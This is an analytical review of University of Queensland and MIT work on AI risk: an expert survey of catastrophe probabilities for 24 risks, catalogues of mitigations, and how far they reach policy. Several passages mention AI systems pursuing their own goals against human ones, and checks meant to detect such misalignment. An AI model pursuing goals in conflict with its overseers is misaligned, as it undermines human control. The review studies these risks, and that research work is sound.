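The choice of measure matters most for false information, which ranks fifth by mean severity but not by probability of catastrophe. With mitigations, the estimated probability of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals fell by 8 percentage points to 9 per cent, so it must have started at about 17 per cent, roughly level with competitive dynamics. Governance failure was at about 14 per cent. For somebody who cares mainly about the worst outcomes, AI pursuing its own goals belongs in the top five instead of false information.

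The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means drawing many new panels at random from the real one and seeing how much the average moves. This doesn't measure whether the panel is right. The intervals for the first four risks overlap heavily, so another panel recruited in the same way might well rank them differently.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated probability of catastrophe of at least 10 per cent. That count is also fragile, because the interval for false information extends below 10 per cent and other risks may be just as close to the threshold. Saeri and colleagues call 10 per cent a descriptive reference level and accept that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

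The ranking can be checked against a separate question, in which all 272 members, whatever their field, saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8 per cent of members, followed by power centralization (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (both 21.6). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have had about 12.5 per cent.

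Weapons, power centralization and dangerous capabilities are in the top five on both measures, so they are the safest choices for the panel's top risks. Competitive dynamics and false information are not in the top five on both. The largest gap between the measures that Saeri and colleagues mention is for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. They suggest that panel members may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field, or care about things that the severity scale doesn't capture.

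### What mitigations would change

Mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk in the second scenario. The probability of catastrophe stayed above 5 per cent for all 24 risks and above 10 per cent for five of them. It was 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11 per cent for power centralization and for inequality and unemployment.

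Competitive dynamics fell by 10 points, to 7 per cent. One panel member thought there were "very easy things" companies could do to reduce competition between them, such as setting up a mutual insurer through which they would police one another, but was less sure about rivalry between countries. Power centralization fell by only about 7 points, and a member argued that it would persist because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

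Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk may fall further because mitigation works better on it or because it started higher, and that their design can't separate the two. They didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

The figure for environmental harm deserves particular caution because only 34 people rated it. If two of them each moved 50 points out of "catastrophic", the average would drop from 12 to about 9 per cent. It is also unclear how much of the harm they attributed to AI. One member described the environmental risk as already severe without AI, and said that AI adds to it. Another, writing about unequal performance across groups, asked whether to rate the total harm or only the difference from a world without AI, and the two could give very different answers.

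### Who is exposed and who should act

Panel members rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk and how responsible each actor is for addressing it. Vulnerability combined an actor's exposure to AI with how badly it would suffer. Responsibility combined obligation, capability and causal influence.

The experts judged AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people whom AI decisions affect indirectly) the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers typically got 3 or 4. Companies that provide computing power, cloud services or data mostly got 2.

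The responsibility ratings are largely the opposite. Governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose AI got 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while affected stakeholders mostly got 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues describe infrastructure providers' responsibility as comparatively low in one passage and as moderate to high for many risks in another.

The dissenting members had some good arguments. One compared AI to a knife: if the law held manufacturers responsible for stabbings, they would make blunt knives and attackers would use clubs. Another objected that holding regulators responsible for AI fraud is like blaming judges for crime, since a regulator's job is to make somebody else deal with the risk. Saeri and colleagues agree that the dispute over responsibility is largely a dispute about values, which further data won't settle.

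The researchers see the gap between who is vulnerable and who is responsible as a moral hazard, in which those who could prevent a harm don't bear the consequences. They acknowledge that the same gap exists in aviation and medicine, where manufacturers and regulators protect a public that can't protect itself. In those industries, mandatory standards and liability give manufacturers a reason to take care, and the researchers argue that AI mostly lacks such rules. Their argument seems right, but it rests on economics and a comparison of industries, because the survey shows only that the panel saw the gap.

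Panel members also rated 14 sectors of the economy and judged information, national security and finance the most vulnerable. In Burnham's article *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery links information to manipulation and loss of privacy, national security to cyberattacks and hostile states, and finance to fraud and market manipulation. Health care received a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance.

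Hotels, restaurants and "other services" were near the bottom, which may be a product of the grouping, since that sector also includes civil society and religious organisations. One member recalled a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. The University of Queensland announced the result for the "information" sector as a threat to information technology, but that sector also covers publishing, film, broadcasting and telecommunications.

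### Two versions of the consensus rule

For vulnerability and responsibility, the team declared a consensus when at least 90 per cent of ratings were within one point of the median and a large enough share of people had chosen the median itself. That share is more than 60 per cent in the methods section but more than 50 per cent in the supplement, and the chart captions include only the 90 per cent condition. If 50 people rate an actor, and 28 choose 4 while another 18 choose 3 or 5, the median is 4. Then 92 per cent of ratings are within one point of the median but only 56 per cent are the median itself, which is a consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the one in the methods section.

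Among the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent reached consensus, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The consensus rule may explain part of that difference. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the raters chose 5, which almost satisfies the rule's condition about the median. But only ratings of 4 and 5 then count as close, while a median of 3 allows 2, 3 and 4.

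The team set no consensus rule for severity because each expert gave a spread of probabilities rather than a single rating. It reports averages, and says that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. An average of 20 per cent could mean that everyone on the panel said 20, or that most said 5 and a few said 80.

### Why AI welfare is missing from the charts

AI welfare was one of the 24 risks, and 48 people rated it, but Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main figures on severity, vulnerability and responsibility. None of the ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems. The instructions were to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which several members found difficult. The seven actors and 14 sectors didn't include AI systems either.

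The comments show that members were answering different questions. One member thought there was a more than 99.999 per cent chance that the risk was nothing at all, but that in the remaining case AI might suffer on a scale far beyond factory farming. Another was more concerned about people making harmful decisions because they wrongly believe that AI can suffer, so a high rating from that member would have nothing to do with the welfare of AI.

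The authors caution against reading the low ratings to mean that AI welfare is unimportant. Yet they include it in their claim that all 24 risks had more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigations. The claim would be safer if it covered only the other 23.

### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

If a million deaths and $100 billion count as equally catastrophic on the scale, one death is equivalent to $100,000. Saeri and colleagues admit that the levels may not match across areas of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

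The financial threshold is the least dramatic of the three. One panel member calculated that losses would cross it if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, and thought this could happen even if AI made society richer overall.

The survey also didn't make clear whether a catastrophe had to be one event or could build up gradually. At least one member added up losses over time. In comments on fraud, cyberattacks and false information, they put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and concluded that existing losses from scams and cybercrime already exceed it. Anyone who reads the scale that way should answer close to 100 per cent, while someone who imagines a single disaster might answer 2 per cent for the same risk.

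The team had anticipated part of this problem. In pilot interviews, where six experts thought aloud as they filled in the survey, the threshold for "catastrophic" was $10 billion. The team raised it to $100 billion because some harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap between "severe", which stops at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", and one member asked where to put a loss that fell in it. The team judged that a sixth level would have made the survey harder without making it much more precise.

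Their general defence is that no scale can make ten kinds of harm exactly equal, and that leaving out rights and democracy would have been worse. That is fair, but they could have asked members which kind of harm each had in mind. Each person gave a single set of points for each risk and scenario, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities is about deaths rather than money, except where someone explained their points in a comment.

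This weakens the comparison with other dangerous technologies. Thompson told MIT Sloan that risks at this level would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation, and the paper makes a similar argument from two frameworks for tolerable risk, both American guidelines for dam safety. A 10 per cent chance that a dam will kill a million people would certainly be intolerable, but governments already seem to tolerate something like a 10 per cent chance of $100 billion in worldwide fraud losses over five years.

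### Why the probabilities don't add up

Eighteen risks had average probabilities of at least 10 per cent. These can't be added to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the total would be at least 180 per cent. Treating the risks as independent would give at least 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but they aren't independent. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate a combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one. If the averages are taken at face value, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5 per cent, the highest average for any single risk. How much higher it is depends on how much the risks overlap.

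Some of the risks overlap a great deal. The repository's categories for dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons were already hard to separate, and the authors accept that AI helping somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The two highest probabilities in the study may therefore partly describe the same event. The authors say in their supplement that they chose the taxonomy because its creators had designed its categories to be mutually exclusive, but they say in a footnote to the main text that Slattery and colleagues didn't treat the risks that way.

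Other categories cause each other. Burnham reports that Slattery describes competitive dynamics as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If two companies race to release a model and someone uses it to shut down power grids, members could have counted the same blackout under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. One member gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe because it leads directly to other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because they thought it did almost no harm in itself and its consequences belonged under other headings. Both approaches are reasonable, but they make the ranking depend on how members assigned harms to categories.

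### Specialists and forecasters

The panel members know about AI risk but don't have a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues chose them anyway because they thought a generalist forecaster couldn't distinguish 24 technical risks. They accept the drawback that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, whose past predictions have been unusually accurate.

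Selection probably pushes the figures up further. Four in five of the people the team invited by name or through colleagues didn't complete the survey, and worried experts had more reason to go through its three rounds. Some other participants nominated themselves. Participants rated only their own fields, and people tend to enter a field like AI-enabled weapons because they think it matters. The authors acknowledge all of this and describe the results as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

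The question about top concerns partly corrects for the last of these biases, because everyone considered every risk when answering it. The answers support three of the top five. But the question only ranks the risks, so it can't show whether a figure of 21.5 per cent should be 2 per cent.

Saeri and colleagues report that participants in forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, at least 60 times lower than the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities. They point out that the comparison isn't fair, because a catastrophe in the tournament they cite meant about 800 million deaths. An event that kills a million people is much more likely than one that kills 800 million, and a loss of $100 billion is even more likely. Nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if both groups answered the same question.

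The authors also write that their results agree "within an order of magnitude" with estimates from forecasting platforms. That isn't very reassuring, since 10 per cent is within an order of magnitude of 1 per cent. They cite a question on the platform Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than the panel's, and the one for money is twice as high.

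*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports, though, that both experts and superforecasters surveyed in May and June 2026 considered a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. The Queensland and MIT panel considered a period ending nearly 20 years earlier, so the two results are compatible.

Saeri and colleagues propose repeating the survey as AI changes and running a separate Delphi study to agree on a better severity scale. The scale seems more urgent, because repeating the survey with the current scale would show whether experts had become more worried but not what they were worried about.

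### Did the press turn it into millions of deaths?

A prominent Axios report, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), begins by giving one-in-five odds that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do mass harm that "could kill millions". It gives the full definition, including the $100 billion and the intangible harms, a few paragraphs later. A reader who stops after the first sentence will think the experts predicted mass death.

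The article also wrongly presents the top five as the risks with the highest probabilities of catastrophe, when they are the five with the highest mean severity. It implies that all five stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations, but competitive dynamics fell to 7 per cent and false information wasn't above 10 per cent either.

IDM's Australian report, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, handles the definition better, giving deaths, money and damage to democracy or privacy in its second sentence. PPC Land, a trade publication, takes the opposite slant to Axios, using the study to argue that the debate has focused too long on science fiction while slower structural harms build up. The probabilities for environmental harm and inequality stay above 10 per cent with mitigations, which supports this reading. But so do those for weapons and dangerous capabilities, the two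 risks with the highest probabilities under business as usual.

Shorter versions are easy to write because the paper's own abstract and conclusion give only deaths and financial losses as examples of a catastrophe, leaving out the intangible harms. MIT Sloan's press release includes these as "comparable harms" and warns against combining the separate probabilities into one. Slattery was more cautious than most of the headlines in his interview with Burnham, saying, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

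## How did the group catalogue the measures against AI risks?

The group has catalogued measures against AI risks twice, in a quick scan of 13 documents published in 2025 and a systematic review of 47 published in November 2026. In both, the group defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. This includes software that blocks dangerous answers and rules that protect employees who report safety problems.

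### Thirteen hand-picked documents

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) draws 831 mitigations from documents published between 2023 and 2025. These include the generative AI profile from the US standards institute NIST, a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed. The team published an earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), in July, five months before the paper.

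The scan was less rigorous than a systematic review. The researchers started with documents they knew from earlier projects, then checked reference lists, monitored the social media accounts of relevant authors and organisations, and looked for work by prominent people. They did no systematic search and screened documents informally, so nobody can estimate how many suitable documents they missed.

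Their choices also favour documents from circles close to the group. Risto Uuk and Stephen Casper, who both worked on the AI Risk Repository, are each first author on one of the 13 documents. A third comes from the Future of Life Institute, one of Uuk's affiliations in 2024. These three supply 130 of the 831 entries, or 16 per cent. People in the field discuss all three widely, so a more formal search might well have found them too.

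The focus on well-known documents probably matters more. Most of them are about companies that develop or deploy the most advanced AI systems, and they contain much less for regulators, organisations that buy AI, or members of the public. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives the example of a customer who has to deal with a shop's AI assistant to return a faulty item.

### Five possible arrangements

The researchers began with the mitigations from four documents and tried grouping them in five ways:

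- by stage of risk management, such as identifying a risk or assessing it
- by stage in the life of an AI system, from design to use
- by who carries out the mitigation or is affected by it
- by the risk it addresses
- by whether it changes the technology or the behaviour of people and organisations

The scheme that accommodated the most mitigations combined life stage with the distinction between technology and behaviour. The team went through three rounds of classifying the entries, revising the scheme to include those that didn't fit, and trying it on another document. This resembles the best-fit framework synthesis behind the risk taxonomies, except that the team didn't start from a single published framework.

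The result has four categories and 23 subcategories. The numbers are entries.

| Category | Total | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35), safety decision frameworks (31), societal impact assessment (28), environmental impact management (11), whistleblower protection (10), conflict of interest protections (8) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38), model and infrastructure security (32), content safety controls (22), model alignment (9) |
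| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57), post-deployment monitoring (50), incident response and recovery (30), access management (23), staged deployment (8) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37), incident reporting (30), governance disclosure (24), third-party system access (19), user rights and recourse (19) |

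The subcategories in the last row add up to 173, not 171, which makes no practical difference.

The team classified 815 of the 831 mitigations, or 98 per cent. The researchers had adjusted the categories to fit many of the same entries, so a high rate is unsurprising. Most of the 16 they couldn't classify are either too broad, such as a "safety-first culture", or outside the usual work of managing a product, such as avoiding hype or testifying to policymakers. It is harder to explain why they couldn't classify a proposal to design models so that modifying them for malicious purposes costs too much, since this sounds like model safety engineering.

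An outside study, *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), is a better test of whether the scheme is complete. It examines how people responded to real AI incidents and adds categories and subcategories to the taxonomy based on those cases. The 2025 scheme covered nearly everything that its 13 documents propose, but it lacked categories for some of what organisations do when something goes wrong.

### What counts as red teaming or risk management?

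In red teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Saeri and colleagues note that the term covers many methods and kinds of threat, and that there is little agreement on who should do it. A company could report that it had done red teaming if its engineers spent an afternoon trying to make a chatbot swear, or if it paid outside biologists to find out over several weeks whether a model helps with weapons.

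The taxonomy puts red teaming under testing and auditing, along with benchmarks, formal audits, and bug bounties (rewards for people who report faults). This grouping makes testing and auditing the largest subcategory, but an entry's classification doesn't show who does the testing or what they look for. In July 2025 the MIT AI Risk Initiative considered dividing the subcategory by when the testing happens, who does it, or what it assesses, but the December paper kept it as one subcategory.

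Risk management was even harder to define. All 13 documents mention it, but they differ on what it includes. NIST's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Another framework lists identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, and governing the whole process. The entries in this subcategory include checking whether a laboratory's safety framework is adequate, analysing how parts of a system might interact dangerously, and updating the checks a company makes before it buys a generative AI product.

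Even specialists seem unsure of the term. One of the 13 documents is a 2023 survey in which experts rated about 50 safety practices. For enterprise risk management, 26 per cent answered "I don't know", a higher share than for any other practice. The Initiative sensibly concludes that an organisation could do almost anything about AI risk and claim to be managing it.

The taxonomy defines risk management as systematic methods that "identify, evaluate, and manage AI risks". Read literally, that could include most of the other 22 subcategories. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that risk management overlaps with safety decision frameworks, risk disclosure and post-deployment monitoring.

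### How finely a document lists its items

The NIST profile supplies 203 of the 831 mitigations, and a 2023 paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology supplies 170. Together they make up 45 per cent of the database, and the six shortest lists combined make up 14 per cent. SB 1047, which would have bound companies by law, supplies ten mitigations.

The totals therefore depend heavily on how finely two documents divide their lists. The AI Risk Repository's counts have the same weakness, but it is worse here because there are so few documents.

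Counting documents instead of entries can reverse a comparison. Safety decision frameworks, which are commitments that limit when a company may develop or release a more capable model, have 31 entries from 11 of the 13 documents. Data governance has 57 entries, but they come from only seven documents.

Model alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values and intentions, has nine entries from five documents. In July 2025 the Initiative singled it out as rarely mentioned despite its importance for catastrophic risks. This may be a real gap, or the count may be low because an author can cover years of alignment research with "train the model on human feedback", whereas a plan for handling incidents divides naturally into ten steps. Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a mitigation appears does not indicate how important it is or how many organisations have adopted it.

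### The systematic review of 2026

The group presents the AI Risk Mitigation Repository on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page. The repository fixes most of the faults in the search. The researchers published a protocol and followed PRISMA, the usual reporting standard for systematic reviews.

| | 2025 scan | 2026 repository |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Known documents, their references, prominent authors | Scopus, arXiv and Crossref, with over 12,000 records screened |
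| Outside suggestions | No extensive consultation | 104 experts asked, 90 documents nominated |
| Documents | 13, from 2023 to 2025 | 47, from 2018 to 2026 |
| Mitigations | 831 | 2,206 |
| Classification | Four categories, 23 subcategories | Two axes and four other taxonomies |

A further 45 experts, or possibly some of the same ones, commented on drafts of the new taxonomy.

The documents now contain an average of 47 mitigations each, down from 64, and a single list is less likely to dominate the totals. If the NIST profile still accounts for about 200 entries, its share has fallen from 24 per cent to about 9 per cent. But authors still differ in how finely they divide their lists, and about half of the documents date from 2025, so the totals are weighted towards measures recommended that year.

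The new taxonomy has two axes. The *domain* is what a mitigation aims to achieve, and the *instrument* is how it brings about change. For example, a government might require companies to test whether their models leak personal data, and a company might install a filter that removes personal data from its chatbot's answers. Both measures aim to protect privacy, but the government uses law and the company uses software.

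The 2025 scheme mixed aims with means. "Transparency and accountability" is mostly an aim and "technical and security" is largely a means, so a technical tool that makes a system more transparent could go under either. With separate axes for aims and means, a coder can record both.

The team also classifies each mitigation by actor, by stage in the AI system's life, by the risk it addresses and by its function in risk management. It had tried all four arrangements in 2025, but that year's scheme used only the life stages, and only in part. Keeping all four is better than choosing the one that fits most entries, because a regulator and an engineer want to search the same list in different ways. It also partly solves the problem with risk management, which is now a property that any mitigation can have as well as a kind of activity.

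The classification by risk fills the most serious gap in the earlier database. Seven of the 13 documents in the scan explicitly connect mitigations to risks, and those seven supplied 539 of the entries. But the extractors recorded only an identifier, a name and a description for each entry, so the database lost the connection unless the description mentioned the risk. A company worried about misinformation needs different measures from one worried about a model that can design weapons, but neither could filter the list by risk.

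### One mitigation, classified

The Unified Control Framework, a 2025 list of 42 controls for companies that use AI, includes "implement AI alignment validation system", which means checking that an AI system pursues the goals people intended. Under the 2025 taxonomy, this control probably belongs in model alignment, since Saeri and colleagues give "value alignment verification systems" as an example of that subcategory. It could also defensibly go under testing and auditing.

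The 2026 scheme has six questions about it. In the answers below, the risk comes from the framework itself. The other answers are plain-language illustrations, not the repository's own codes.

| Question | Plausible answer |
|---|---|
| What does it aim to achieve? | An AI system that acts in line with human goals and values |
| How does it bring about change? | Through a technical check on the system |
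| Who carries it out? | The developer, or a company that deploys somebody else's model |
| When? | During testing, and again after a major update |
| Which risk does it address? | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones |
| Which part of risk management does it support? | Assessing the risk |

Two of these answers are less certain than the others. The Unified Control Framework is for companies in general, many of which buy their models, so a coder might choose the deployer over the developer. The control's function is also less certain, because the check only finds a misaligned system. Somebody still has to retrain the system or keep it off the market, and if the control includes that step, it treats the risk as well as assessing it.

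### Mostly jobs for developers and deployers

About 55 per cent of the repository's mitigations target AI systems. Developers would carry out about 41 per cent of the mitigations, and deployers, the organisations that put AI systems into use, would carry out 33 per cent. If each mitigation has only one actor, about a quarter are left for everyone else, including governments.

A quarter seems low, given that the 272 experts in the group's survey held governments, regulators and standards bodies highly responsible for addressing AI risks. The low share doesn't prove that governments lack options, because many authors write these lists as advice to companies and the repository doesn't cover every law or standard.

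Three subjects each account for less than 2 per cent of mitigations, which means at most 44 entries:

- oversight of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision
- societal resilience, or helping society withstand the harm that AI does
- compute stewardship, the responsible management of the computing power that AI needs

The low figure for agents is partly due to the inclusion rules. The reviewers excluded documents about a single type of AI system, so a framework only about controlling agents would presumably not qualify. They can't have applied the rule very strictly, since the repository includes the NIST profile on generative AI. Even so, a low count in a collection of general frameworks doesn't show that specialists have neglected agents.

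No such rule obviously works against societal resilience, which includes measures that would help even if every attempt to control AI systems failed, such as preparing hospitals for cyberattacks. Its low share looks more like a real gap in the thinking behind general frameworks.

### Language models as research assistants

The group's use of language models changed between the two reviews. In 2025 it had planned to rely heavily on them to find and classify mitigations in documents. The researchers gave a document to Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus or OpenAI's o3 and asked for a list of its mitigations. Partway through, they discovered that the models sometimes missed mitigations, merged several into one, or invented some. The team then checked the documents by hand for missing or invented mitigations.

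Classification went better. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude 4 Sonnet the draft taxonomy and a mitigation's name and description. They asked for the best category, a confidence score and a justification, and told the model to flag any mitigation that fitted no category. A team member then read each suggestion and accepted or changed it.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that the models were more useful for this task because people reviewed every classification. This review is a safeguard, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because they don't report how often reviewers changed the models' suggestions. Reviewers who see a model's answer and reasons first may also be inclined to agree.

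Still, there is a good reason to trust models more with classifying mitigations than with finding them. A reviewer can correct a wrong category from the entry itself, but to catch a missed mitigation they must reread the whole document, which removes most of the time saved by using a model.

For the 2026 repository, models helped classify mitigations under all five taxonomies, and the team checked the coding against human reviewers. Using models is appealing because classifying 2,206 mitigations on two axes and under four other taxonomies takes more than 13,000 decisions. The performance of early 2025 models is also a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

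High agreement overall wouldn't guarantee that the small categories are right. In a random check of 200 mitigations, a category with 2 per cent of entries would come up about four times, too few to show whether the model classifies those entries correctly. Suppose the repository contained 60 mitigations on the oversight of agents and the model put 20 of them in other categories. The published share would be 1.8 per cent instead of 2.7, and the subject would seem more neglected than it is. Errors of that size would barely change the large shares, such as the 41 per cent for developers.

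### PRIMER

Along with the repository, the group proposed PRIMER, a standard for describing mitigations consistently. The group recommends that developers and deployers use it to report what they do about AI risks.

Saeri's study of the world's 100 largest companies shows the need for such a catalogue. It found that 71 companies publicly reported at least one mitigation, but they rarely connected a mitigation to a specific risk. A reader who learns that a company has an AI ethics board can't tell whether the board deals with biased hiring software, stolen data or neither.

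Existing reporting schemes don't require that connection either. The Hiroshima AI Process's voluntary framework, in place since February 2025, produced the first structured reports on how companies manage AI risk. Its questions don't cover which risks a company faces or which mitigation addresses each risk. According to Saeri, a company could complete its report without naming any AI risk it faces.

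Better descriptions would help most with vague terms. "We red-team our models" means little. A more useful description, invented here as an example, is "An outside security firm tries to extract personal data from each model before release." It specifies the actor, action, timing and risk, and a customer or regulator could ask for the results. A company could still write this without doing the tests well, so consistent reporting would make claims easier to check but wouldn't verify them. PRIMER is also only a proposal, and companies with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to adopt it.

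### No measure of what works

Neither catalogue assesses whether a mitigation works, so a proven mitigation and a new, untested one each get one row. Saeri and colleagues state that the 2025 taxonomy doesn't evaluate the mitigations' effectiveness, cost or effects on one another. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives a similar warning about the 2026 repository, which also doesn't record which mitigations organisations use.

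Some of the source documents contain judgements about effectiveness. Uuk and colleagues surveyed experts on mitigations for general-purpose AI, and the three that stood out were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. The 2025 database took 28 entries from that paper but had no field for the experts' ratings. Expert opinion would be a reasonable guide to which measures to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

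Experts in the group's survey expected unspecified "pragmatic mitigations" to reduce the risks. The repository lists 2,206 possible measures, but without evidence on their effectiveness, readers can't tell which ones would reduce the risks. This also limits what they can conclude from the survey.

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for people under 18, sorts countermeasures into the 23 subcategories of the 2025 taxonomy and records whether researchers have only proposed each one, have designed or implemented it, or have evaluated it. Adding that information to the repository would be a modest improvement, but it would take a lot of reading because the evidence for a mitigation is often in a different paper from the framework that recommends it. The label "evaluated" would mean only that somebody had tested the measure, so users would still have to look up the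 result.

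## Have the taxonomies helped policymakers?

The taxonomies have helped people who study AI policy, but it is much less clear that they have changed what any government does. Their best-documented use in this area is a map of more than 1,000 laws and other policy documents, which the group built with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

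An official may cite the AI Risk Repository in a footnote without using it again. An agency may adopt its categories, for instance by sorting complaints into the 24 subdomains. The repository informs a decision only if officials choose a measure partly because of it, and it improves an outcome only if that measure reduces harm.

| Level of use | What would show it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A policy document names the work | Journalists and policy researchers cite it |
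| Adoption | A public body sorts risks with the categories | CSET, which isn't a public body, does so jointly with the group |
| Decision | Officials credit the work with a choice they made | None in the Australian cases below |
| Outcome | Less harm than there would otherwise have been | None in the Australian cases below |

Similar categories in an official document don't show that policymakers adopted them from the repository. The repository took in risks from the US standards institute NIST and the British government, so the official document may be the source. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* states that the team works with governments, but this doesn't show that those governments use the taxonomies.

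### Where Australian officials got their advice

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) is the Australian Government's core advice to organisations that develop or use AI. It lists an international standard on AI management systems and two NIST publications as key examples of the documents it aligns with. The guidance sorts harms by who suffers them (individuals, groups and communities, or societal structures) rather than by the repository's seven domains, and adds commercial, reputational and regulatory risks to the organisation itself.

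The Productivity Commission gave the taxonomies a better chance to be useful when it asked the government to pause its plans for guardrails on high-risk AI. It wanted a "gap analysis" first, to identify which risks existing regulators can handle, and that analysis needs a list of risks. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes research on part of the question, in which 64 experts assessed five national-scale threats, far fewer than the domain taxonomy's 24 subdomains. The researchers took their method from the United Kingdom's National Risk Assessment, so a government had already used it.

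The Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, in August 2026, is about what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations interact, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). This topic belongs to the repository's subdomain on multi-agent risks, but the government commissioned the report from the Gradient Institute in Sydney, not from the Queensland group. Gradient Institute claims in its review of 2025 to have shaped 80 per cent of the Australian Government's AI guides for industry. "Shaped" could mean anything from writing a guide to commenting on a draft, and nobody outside the institute has confirmed the figure. Still, an organisation that officials hire to write a report can influence policy more directly than one that publishes a database and hopes officials will use it.

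The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026) lists Australian contributors to that report, and the University of Queensland isn't among them. This is weak evidence that the university didn't contribute, because the department lists its expert representative and some civil society and industry groups, and might have left out a university that did. The list includes Harmony Intelligence, a company where two of the repository's authors worked, but this doesn't show that anyone used the repository.

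These are a handful of documents from one government, and they are no guide to what officials use in Brussels, London or Washington.

In the United States, the group's expert survey entered the policy debate through the press. In June 2026, TechTarget used it to ask whether governments respond to all the risks experts identify or mainly to those that fit existing security policy. The article's main example was an executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced AI models. TechTarget traced the order to fears about cybersecurity, including reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. The article cites the survey, but if its account is right, the survey did not prompt the order.

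### A map of more than 1,000 documents

CSET's AGORA collection contains laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. In *Introducing AGORA*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) argue that a lack of shared concepts makes AI governance harder to track, understand and improve. They wrote their own taxonomy in response, so at least two taxonomies now cover CSET's documents.

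The pilot project, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* by Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), applied the repository's categories to over 950 of these documents. Saeri, Graham and Noetel were among its nine authors. An update in April 2026 raised the total to more than 1,000, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

A language model did the coding. To choose one, the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, and picked Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every document, the model gives each of the 24 subdomains one of three scores:

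1. No coverage: the document doesn't mention the risk.
2. Minimal coverage: it mentions the risk in at most a few sentences, without specific measures.
3. Good coverage: it sets out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

The model also scores 14 sectors of the economy in a similar way.

Six documents are very few for checking 24 categories, some of them rare. Judging by the model's later count, there is about a 92 per cent chance that six federal documents drawn at random would include no mention of multi-agent risks. A test of that size can show that a model's classifications are broadly sensible, but not that it identifies the rare risks, which are the ones the map shows as neglected.

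The team has already found one systematic error. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* page warns that the model tends to mark a risk as covered when a document merely uses governance language. The Initiative's older *AI Governance Map* page said the team couldn't use the high ranking of "governance failure" because the model had misinterpreted the term so badly. The scoring rules now exclude documents that describe governance structures without describing how they might fail. The team makes spot checks, and a systematic validation study is still under way.

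### What US federal documents cover

The most detailed results come from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which covers the 684 federal documents in AGORA whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows the six risks mentioned in the most documents and the five mentioned in the fewest.

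| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Good coverage, among those that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 16% |
| Privacy | 184 | 27% | 26% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 44% |
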